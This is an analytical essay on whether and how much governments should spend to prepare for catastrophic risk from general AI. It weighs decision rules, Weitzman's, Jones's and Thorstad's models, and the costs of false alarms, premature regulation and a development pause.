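Suppose a government can do nothing, prepare, or pause AI development. Safe general AI is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Preparing costs 1. A pause costs 10, because it delays other useful kinds of AI, and it reliably keeps general AI from arriving in the period. The results are:

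| | No general AI | General AI is safe anyway | Dangerous, and preparing works | Dangerous, and preparing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Prepare | −1 | 99 | 99 | −1,001 |
| Pause | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

To calculate expected values, suppose that p is 10%, q is 5% and preparing removes half the risk. The four columns then have probabilities of 90%, 9.5%, 0.25% and 0.25%.

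| | Expected value | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.5 | −1,000 | 1,099 |
| Prepare | 6.25 | −1,001 | 991 |
| Pause | −10 | −10 | 110 |

Expected value ranks preparing best and a pause worst. Maximin ranks a pause best and preparing worst, below even doing nothing. Minimax regret also ranks a pause best, but it ranks doing nothing worst.

Maximin ranks preparing last because it might fail, leaving the government with both the catastrophe and the cost of preparing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a similar case in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. A chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. On one theory the lake will die whatever people do, so the worst result of treating it is a dead lake and sick animals. Under maximin people should therefore leave the lake alone, while under minimax regret they should treat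 it. Hansson accepts the maximin answer because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. But that reasoning would rule out paying for nearly every safety measure, since hardly any are certain to work.

Changing the assumptions can also overturn the case for a pause. If another country might secretly carry on, the worst result of a pause is −1,010, and doing nothing is then the best choice under maximin. Under minimax regret, the best choice depends on how good general AI would be. If its benefits are worth 1,000 instead of 100, the greatest regret from a pause rises to 1,010, while the greatest regret from preparing is still 991, so preparing becomes the best choice.

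Decision rules that don't use probabilities therefore don't strengthen the argument for preparing. Maximin leads to a pause or to nothing, and minimax regret supports preparing only if general AI would be extremely valuable.

### Does decision theory lead to precaution?

The example is also relevant to Bengio's claim that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. Whether it does depends on which decision theory and which precaution he means.

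Getting from decision theory to precaution requires an extra premise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two candidates. People may be averse to ambiguity, and decide as if the odds were unfavorable when they can't give sharp probabilities. Or they may be averse to risk, and give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a third premise, from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. They compare a well-understood option with one that might bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is.

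Each premise is reasonable, but someone could rationally reject any of them. AI's surprises so far include both break-ins at real companies and chatbots that many people find useful, so it isn't obvious that most of its surprises are unpleasant. Pessimism also doesn't always lead to a ban. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who assumes the worst about how a developer learns of a technology's dangers. Her best policy is a limit on research and development, which she loosens or tightens as she learns more.

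Bengio would do better to rely on a range of probabilities, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If a measure is worth its cost at both ends of the range, we don't need to know where in the range the true probability lies. The AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% by 2100 is about 0.03% to 1.6% per decade. If the $10 billion program removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 0.003% per decade, so it is easily worth its cost at both ends. If it removes a hundredth, it roughly breaks even at the low end. If it removes only a thousandth, it breaks even at 0.3%, which falls inside the range, so we can't tell from the range whether the program is worth its cost.

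Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a range of guesses is still guesswork. But if the program removes a tenth of the risk, it would be worth its cost even if the experts' low figure were ten times too high. The superforecasters' range is a bigger problem, because its low end is almost zero, and no program would be worth its cost at that level of risk. A government can approve the program without trusting any particular number, but it needs some reason to think the risk isn't practically zero.

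## How much spending the argument supports and where it stops

If a $10 billion program passes the test, a government might fund a second program and then a tenth, until it was spending everything it had on AI safety. Some critics think the argument leads to this because a large enough loss seems to justify any amount of spending, and they are right about one version of the argument.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

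In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described a case in which willingness to pay has no limit. From 22 scientific studies, he guessed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the Earth by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates," but it is hard to do much better because no one has observed a world that hot.

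Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. People can estimate the width from past data, but limited data never rules out a wider curve, which would make extreme disasters far more likely. Once people allow for every possible width, the chance of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. But the harm rises quickly, because losing a dollar hurts more when people have fewer dollars left.

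Suppose that each step up in severity makes a disaster half as likely but three times as harmful. Each step then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the step before, so the total has no limit. If each step instead made the disaster a quarter as likely, it would add only three quarters as much as the step before, and the total would be finite.

Weitzman proved, in what he called the dismal theorem, that in the fat-tailed case the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption grows without limit. Getting a finite answer requires a limit on how bad things can get, which Weitzman set using something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilization. Nobody knows that value, and the answer depends heavily on it. In one of his examples, if a catastrophe that would end all life has a 0.5% chance and civilization is worth 1,000 times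 current consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 times consumption, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

Weitzman's short list of other disasters the theorem might cover includes "runaway computer systems," pandemics and asteroids. He thought climate change was more pressing than any of them, though he admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition."

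The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's dread of poverty grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Anyone with such preferences would give up nearly everything to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing it all, but real people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details. Nordhaus's reply doesn't refute the basic idea that a poorly understood worst case can matter more than the most likely outcome, but that idea doesn't require unlimited spending.

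The case for preparing for general AI doesn't depend on the theorem. In the worked example, L is $3.4 quadrillion, the loss if every American alive today dies, which is the worst that can happen to them. For a skeptic who puts p and q at 5% each, even a program that removed the entire risk would be worth at most 0.25% × $3.4 quadrillion, or $8.5 trillion, which is $25,000 for each American. A program that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth at most $85 billion.

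### Jones and the Covid comparison

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used Covid-19 to estimate how much people should spend on AI's existential risk. The pandemic killed about 1.3 million Americans, with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and people cut back so much on ordinary activity that the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. In effect, Americans spent that 4% to deal with a 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think AI's risk over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests that spending a similar share of GDP on it might be worthwhile.

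He admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. For a skeptic, the bigger difference is the evidence. In 2020 people could see the virus killing their neighbors, and staying home plainly made them less likely to catch it. With general AI, people dispute the danger and can't be sure what the spending would achieve. The size of the risk is less of a problem for the comparison, because a skeptic who puts p and q at 5% each already accepts a risk of 0.25%.

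Jones then uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but people could spread the payments over 20 years. Spending 5% of income a year for that long comes to $85,000. Jones therefore thinks spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For the skeptic's 0.25% risk, the same reasoning gives about 1.5% of income a year, and only if the money removes the whole risk.

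### The model and its results

To allow for spending that works imperfectly, Jones built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. His main assumptions are:

- If people spend nothing, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The danger arrives after ten years.
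- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If people spend G years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G.

The first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points and the second by 0.125, so each further dollar achieves less. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

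| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
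| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, such as an initial risk from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

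The runs in which the best amount of spending is zero mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little good. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if either the spending is a fifth as effective or the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The best amount rises steeply once any spending is worthwhile, so it is rarely best to spend only a small amount.

### A problem with the ten-year cost

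These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. He values eliminating all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. This plan can't be the best one, because it costs more than twice what eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth.

The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as making the risk a tenth as large, so the 15.8% that Jones recommends for a 1% risk becomes the right amount for a 10% risk. At a 1% risk, with his other assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the book chapter that grew out of this work, still concludes that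 spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

The table shows what both versions imply for people with different values of p, with q kept at 5% and Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

| p | Risk (p × q) | Best spending in Jones's model | Best spending with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.6% of GDP a year | Nothing |
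| 10% | 0.5% | 8.3% | Nothing |
| 20% | 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25.5% | 0.6% |

In Jones's version, spending becomes worthwhile when p passes about 4.7%, so a skeptic who puts p at 5% is just above the threshold. With the full cost included, the threshold is about 47%.

The last column's unfavorable results for the argument depend on Jones's assumption that each dollar removes very little risk. American GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so $10 billion is roughly one part in 2,900 of it. On his assumptions, that much money would remove only about 0.012% of the risk. The $10 billion program in the worked example passed easily when it removed 10% of the risk, but failed for most skeptics when it removed 0.1%. Jones's model shows that spending trillions of dollars is a bad idea if every billion works as poorly as he assumes. It doesn't show whether a few cheap measures would work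 much better.

### Falling returns

In Jones's model, the hundredth $10 billion achieves almost as much as the first. Returns in real programs usually fall faster, because the people running them hire the best researchers and try the most promising ideas first. This is the main reason the argument for preparing doesn't justify unlimited spending.

Suppose every tenfold increase in spending removes another 1% of the risk. For the skeptic at 5% and 5%, each 1% is worth $85 billion. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion costs an extra $9 billion, so it is well worth it. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion costs an extra $90 billion, slightly more than the benefit. The best level of spending is about $37 billion, where the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety.

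Under this assumption, the best amount is proportional to the risk. A skeptic who lowers p from 5% to 0.5% should stop at $3.7 billion, and someone who raises it to 50% should stop at $370 billion. The best amount is also proportional to what the money achieves, so if a tenfold increase in spending removes only 0.1% of the risk, a skeptic who keeps p at 5% should stop at $3.7 billion. Counting the lives of all 8 billion people raises the $37 billion to about $870 billion, but then the rest of the world ought to share the cost.

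Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to safety spending fall, so none of these totals is a recommendation. But as long as L is finite, any plausible pattern of falling returns means that more spending stops being worthwhile at some point. The argument could justify spending everything only if the millionth safety researcher would be nearly as useful as the first.

### Limited income and rival threats

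People also have limited money, and each dollar they give up hurts more than the one before. In Weitzman's example, multiplying the value of civilization by ten raised the payment from 83% of consumption to 98%, because nobody can pay more than 100%. Similarly, in Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises optimal spending only from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%, partly because higher spending leaves people less to live on.

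The same income also has to pay for protection against other dangers. Economists usually judge each project separately and approve it if its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this rule can fail when projects are so large that paying for one leaves people noticeably poorer.

Imagine five independent threats, such as a terrible pandemic and a nuclear attack, and suppose people would give up 25% of their consumption forever to avert any one of them. Adding these up gives 125%, which nobody can pay. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with a moderate degree of risk aversion, people would give up at most 62.5% to avert all five:

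1 / (1 − w) − 1 = 5 × (1 / 0.75 − 1), so w = 62.5%.

If averting each threat costs 15% of remaining consumption, all five projects pass when judged separately. The table shows the net benefit of averting different numbers of threats, expressed as the equivalent permanent rise in consumption.

| Threats averted | Consumption left after paying | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 13% |
| 2 | 72% | 20% |
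| 3 | 61% | 23% |
| 4 | 52% | 22% |
| 5 | 44% | 18% |

Averting all five threats is better than averting none, but it is best to stop at three. By then people have given up so much that giving up a fourth 15% would hurt them more than the fourth threat would. It doesn't matter which three they avert, because the threats in this example are identical. When threats differ, the choice matters a lot, and dealing with the worst one first can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three threats in which the first is the best one to avert alone, yet the best plan is to avert only the other two.

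Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. If two disasters would each halve people's future consumption, Martin and Pindyck calculate that people should pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert one of them, compared with 33% if it were the only threat. The figure is higher because the other disaster may leave people poor, and a further loss hurts poor people more.

To try the method on real threats, Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven of them, and called many of the estimates speculative. With moderate risk aversion, they found that society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With stronger risk aversion, society should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. AI wasn't among the seven. The estimates also convert deaths into lost consumption,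 which is difficult to do, and the later slides *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describe the focus on lost consumption as a problem with the earlier approach.

None of this much weakens the case for a $10 billion program, which costs about 0.03% of a year's GDP. That is too little to make people noticeably poorer, so the ordinary rule still works. It matters for a plan to spend 15% of GDP on AI, since people would still have to deal with pandemics and nuclear war. A long list of small projects raises the same problem. Martin and Pindyck find that if averting each threat is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, people should stop after averting 17. Pinker similarly thinks people can't spread their worry over every possible disaster.

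### Thorstad's result

Many people who think the stakes are practically unlimited are counting future generations. If humanity might last for a billion years, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems worth more than anything a government could do for people alive today. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) used a model developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show a weakness in this reasoning.

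Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v, and that humanity has the same chance r of going extinct in each century. If people survive this century, they gain v and then face the same future again. So the expected value of the future, V, satisfies

V = (1 − r) × (v + V).

Solving this for V gives

V = v(1 − r) / r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. Humanity probably won't last much longer than that, because it has to survive the same danger again and again. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

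Now suppose that people could remove this century's risk completely but couldn't affect later risks. They would be certain to get v + V instead of getting it with probability 1 − r, so they would gain

r × (v + V) = rv + v(1 − r) = v.

Eliminating this century's risk gains exactly one century's worth of value, whether r is 20% or 0.1%, and removing a tenth of the risk gains a tenth of that value. A higher r makes people more likely to lose their future this century, but it also reduces how much future they can expect to have, and the two effects cancel.

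Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so Thorstad also compares reductions of the same number of percentage points. This comparison is even less favorable to people who think the danger is high, because a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when r is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

He also considers a case where each century is more valuable than the last, perhaps because the population grows. If value grows by the same amount each century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v when r is 0.2%, but only 0.5v when r is 20%. Even lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help much if the risk stays high. A permanent 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 0.56v, while a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v.

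People who think the present danger is high can get astronomical values only by assuming a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose r is 20% during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Removing this century's risk is worth 200v if the period lasts only this century, about 28v if it lasts ten centuries, and about v if it lasts fifty. The largest values also require the later risk to be extraordinarily low. For the ten quadrillion future people in Balfour's story to exist, humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries, which is very unlikely unless the risk per century is around one in ten million or less.

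General AI may be the best candidate for a danger people face once and then leave behind. If they learn to control it, it might help them with other threats too. But for the time of perils hypothesis to be true, the risk from war, engineered diseases and technologies nobody has thought of yet would also have to fall and stay low. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. It is at least a bold forecast about the very distant future, and a skeptic who doubts forecasts about the next ten years has no reason to accept it.

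However, this result only slightly weakens the argument for preparing. One century of human existence includes the lives of everyone alive today, so a limit of v still allows the $3.4 quadrillion in the worked example. The limit mainly restricts how much counting distant descendants can add.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley have a different objection to appealing to the interests of future generations. They argue that this reasoning "overshoots," because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices. If a vast future is at stake, a government could justify making everyone alive today poor to reduce the risk very slightly. Voters would never accept that, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it.

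They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which governments already use for road safety. They estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI would benefit Americans alive today enough to justify its cost. They would also let a government spend somewhat more if its citizens were willing to pay for the sake of future people. This extra spending would be modest, because most citizens care about their descendants but wouldn't give up most of their income for them.

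One reply is that voters may think extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths, since it would also end everything that earlier generations built. If so, ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preventing it. But those voters can say how much more they would pay to prevent it, and that amount will be finite. This approach appeals to skeptics because it doesn't require any view about the next billion years. It also sets a familiar limit, since spending stops when the next measure would cost more per life saved than the government pays elsewhere.

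### What people spend now

By these standards, independent work on AI safety is tiny. Benaich's State of AI Report for 2025 put the combined budgets of 11 leading American safety organizations at about $133 million for the year. That figure doesn't include safety spending by AI companies and governments. A program costing $10 billion over a decade would spend about seven and a half times the $133 million each year. One percent of American GDP, the least that Jones thinks is worth spending in most of his cases, is about $290 billion a year, or more than 2,000 times the organizations' combined budgets.

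A field that small couldn't use 2,000 times as much money well. Researchers take years to train, and the few people who can judge their work would have no time for anything else. Much of the money would pay for ordinary AI research under a new name, and some of that research might bring general AI sooner. A government could more easily expand the field several-fold, especially if much of the money went to computing power and equipment, which it can buy faster than it can train people.

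The small budgets don't prove that more money would do much good. They may be small because donors have neglected the field, in which case good projects should be waiting for funds, or because there is little useful work to do yet. fergusq took the second view in the discussion of Chappell's essay, and Marcus's complaint that years of safety work haven't solved the core problem also supports it. But that work may still have reduced the risk, and a government doesn't need a complete solution to justify a modest increase in spending.

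Doubling the $133 million a year for ten years would cost an extra $1.3 billion. For a skeptic who puts p and q at 5% each, the increase is worth the money if it removes more than about one part in 6,400 of the risk. If p were 0.5% instead, it would have to remove about one part in 640. The government could double the budget again if the first doubling clearly helped, or stop after losing about $4 a person if it didn't.

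## The costs of false alarms and premature regulation

A government that delays or bans AI because of a danger that never existed may lose far more than the $4 a person it would cost to double the safety budget. So far, C has mostly meant the price of a research program, which appears in a budget. The losses from a restriction are largely inventions that never get made, so they are easy to leave out of C.

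### Pinker on false alarms

Pinker himself raised the argument for preparing in a 2018 newspaper essay. He imagined someone asking what harm there could be in thinking about terrible risks, since at worst people would take some unnecessary precautions. He answered that false alarms "can themselves be catastrophic." Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq because Saddam Hussein might have been building nuclear weapons, and George W. Bush said the country could not wait for proof that might arrive as a mushroom cloud.

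Bush's argument for invading Iraq has the same form as the argument for preparing: the danger was uncertain, but the possible loss was so large that waiting seemed reckless. The difference is in C. The war killed well over a hundred thousand people, and United Nations inspectors were already in Iraq looking for weapons, so waiting a few more months would have done little harm. Funding safety research doesn't start wars, but some proposals for restricting AI do involve force. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Under such a policy, a false alarm about a secret data center could start a war, as the false alarm about Iraq did.

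The missile gap is a stranger example, because the false alarm led Americans to build more weapons. Satellite photographs eventually showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Americans had feared, which is a good argument for monitoring. The closest parallel to the missile gap today is the fear of falling behind China. Liccardo (2026), in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, warns that slowing innovation will let China write the rules for the next century. He may be right, but the case for racing also relies on an uncertain disaster, so Pinker's warning applies to it too.

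Pinker's next objection is that humanity has a finite budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety." If people can picture a robot uprising as easily as a nuclear war, they may treat the two as equally likely and worry too little about the war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a similar case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that laws written with superintelligence in mind may fit present problems badly. For example, a limit on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it would also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They still wanted some research on extinction risk to continue, and objected only to making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

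The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is decent evidence about public concern, but it doesn't settle whether legislators would be distracted, because their time is limited and work on one risk can take time from another.

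Pinker considered fatalism the greatest danger. If humanity is doomed, he asked, why give up anything to save it? He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the world's future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

The survey doesn't show that warnings cause fatalism, since gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* replies that fear can also motivate people, and reports that fear of catastrophe drew its author into the field. One person's experience is also weak evidence. But fatalism is mainly a reason to be careful about how people discuss the danger, because laboratories can test AI systems without telling anyone that the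 planet is doomed.

### Was the Y2K bug a false alarm?

Pinker called AI takeover a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on January 1, 2000, they would treat the year as 1900. Experts warned that power plants would fail and planes would crash, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Almost nothing happened, and the programmers took the credit. Pinker compared them to a salesman of elephant repellent, because many countries and small businesses had made no repairs and had no trouble either.

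The *Detailed Critique* checks Pinker's own source, a short New York Times article about a Retro Report documentary. The article says that much of the alarm about Y2K was overblown but that "there were also legitimate concerns." According to the documentary, most chips embedded in machines didn't need fixing, and financial markets reopened quickly after the September 11 attacks partly because of what people had learned from the Y2K work.

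Some faults did get through, and they show what unrepaired programs could do. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days when a ground computer failed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. A bank or phone company with thousands of such faults would have been in serious trouble.

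So some of the repairs were necessary. Pinker's good point about the unprepared countries still suggests that much of the $100 billion bought very little. But those countries tended to rely less on computers, and many used software that American companies had already fixed, which weakens the comparison. In the earlier notation, e was high for a bank's main records and close to zero for an elevator.

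Y2K was also a much easier problem than general AI. Programmers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. People still disagree about whether the money was well spent, and they will probably disagree about a $10 billion AI program too if 20 uneventful years follow it.

### The case against early rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued against early regulation for years. He favors "permissionless innovation," a general freedom to build new things unless someone shows they do harm. Thierer (2023), *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, contrasts this with a precautionary principle that keeps new products off the market until a regulator approves them. He argues that this principle has hidden costs in the form of lost products,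 higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. He also thinks a global pause would fail because few countries would give up AI while their rivals kept building it.

One cost of premature regulation is that people learn less. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, quoted in a Reason article on AI, called the precautionary approach "trial without error." If people may act only once they know the outcome, they can't act at all, and they can't learn how to reduce the dangers they already face. This argument holds for most products, but not for one whose first serious failure might be permanent.

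Thierer also argues that rules protect big companies from small ones. In his 2025 congressional testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, he borrowed the phrase "paperwork favors the powerful." If a safety law cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%. If that drove the startup out of business, the public could lose a better or safer product.

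Early rules can also target the wrong technology. Several bills define dangerous AI by the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In October 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, attacked the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because if the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years, and a rule meant for the largest developers will apply to small firms. A legislature can fix this by letting a regulator change the threshold, though that gives the regulator more power.

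Finally, bad rules are hard to repeal, because agencies and established companies come to depend on them. Thierer's own remedy could be just as hard to end. In his 2025 *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, he asked Congress to forbid certain new AI rules for a limited time, so that people could learn which problems were real. One of his precedents was a 1998 law that temporarily banned some internet taxes, but Congress made the ban permanent in 2016.

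Even Thierer doesn't reject every precaution. He concedes that some uses, such as police facial recognition, may need stricter rules, and he told Congress in 2025 that it could consider light federal transparency rules.

### What Germany paid to close its reactors

Thierer names nuclear power as an industry that regulation held back, but he doesn't measure the harm. Economists have measured the harm from Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, uses hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running.

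Germany replaced the lost nuclear power mostly by burning more coal and importing more electricity. The economists estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study put those deaths at about 1,100 a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths alone cost about $130 a year per German, several times the $29 that the $10 billion program would cost each American in total. The economists concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

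Death certificates don't list Germany's nuclear phase-out as a cause, which helps explain why voters could support a policy that killed so many people. Restricting AI could do the same kind of hidden harm, but the German case is easier to judge. The reactors were already working, so their benefits were known, and even the worst reactor accident would leave nearly everyone alive. With general AI, people can only guess at both the benefits they would lose and the disaster they would avoid.

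### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, doctors warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when hardly anyone used it. When the evidence became overwhelming decades later, car engines and refineries were built around lead, and the United States needed more than 20 years to get rid of it.

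The "evidence dilemma" described earlier is the problem of not knowing enough in time. Collingridge argued that knowing more may not help if people learn it after they have lost the power to act. Forecasts don't reliably solve this problem. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that energy forecasters kept predicting for over a decade that solar power would level off, while it grew by about 25% a year. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later, which is close to option value.

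The European Union's AI Act shows the difficulty of regulating a technology early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI by its uses, such as screening job applicants, and contained almost nothing about models that can do thousands of different things. Legislators had to add rules for those models while the bill was moving through Parliament. The rules for high-risk uses then proved hard to apply, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

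Critics of early rules can reasonably cite the AI Act as evidence. But the postponement also shows that legislators can change a bad rule before it does most of its damage. Companies that had already paid lawyers to prepare for 2026 won't get their money back, but that loss is small compared with the German one.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He worried that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

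So far, the most alarming incidents have involved the large developers that SB 1047 was meant to regulate. Newsom's objection that the bill overlooked small models was sensible, but it was a better reason to add rules for small models than to drop the rules for large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Waiting therefore gave California a law that costs developers less to follow, but nobody knows whether it also made the public less safe.

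### The price of a year's delay

The greatest harm of a pause would be losing the good that general AI could have done in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to roughly 60 million a year. If general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delays it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

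About 8 billion people are alive, so 6 million deaths are equivalent, in expected lives lost, to a rise of 0.075 percentage points in the chance of extinction. If general AI is coming, a year's pause must therefore lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 points to save more lives than it loses.

The probability that general AI arrives, p, makes no difference to this result. A pause saves lives only if general AI would have arrived and been dangerous, and it costs these 6 million lives only if general AI would have arrived and been useful. If e now stands for the share of the risk that the pause removes, the pause is worthwhile when

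p × q × e × 8 billion > p × 6 million.

Dividing both sides by p leaves q × e > 0.075%, so somebody who puts p at 1% should give the same answer as somebody who puts it at 99%. Their answer should depend on how dangerous they expect general AI to be. In the table, 0.13% and 23% are the rough values of q for the skeptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

| Chance of catastrophe if general AI arrives (q) | Share of the risk that a year's pause must remove |
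|---|---|
| 0.13% | 58% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 23% | 0.3% |

If the risk is 5%, a year's pause has to remove only 1/67 of it, which seems achievable if researchers use the time well. If the risk is 0.13%, the pause has to remove more than half of it, which seems hopeless.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed benefit. If general AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises tenfold, to 0.75 points. But many of the people it saved would be old. If each person saved gained ten years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the original threshold falls to about 0.02 points.

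However, p stops canceling once a rule also affects the AI that people already use. If the skeptics are right, general AI never arrives and the pause on it costs nothing, but slower approval of an ordinary diagnostic program still costs lives. Suppose a year of broad restrictions costs 60,000 lives in this way, one thousandth of all deaths. (That number is only an illustration.) The restrictions are then worthwhile if

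p × (q × e × 8 billion − 6 million) > 60,000.

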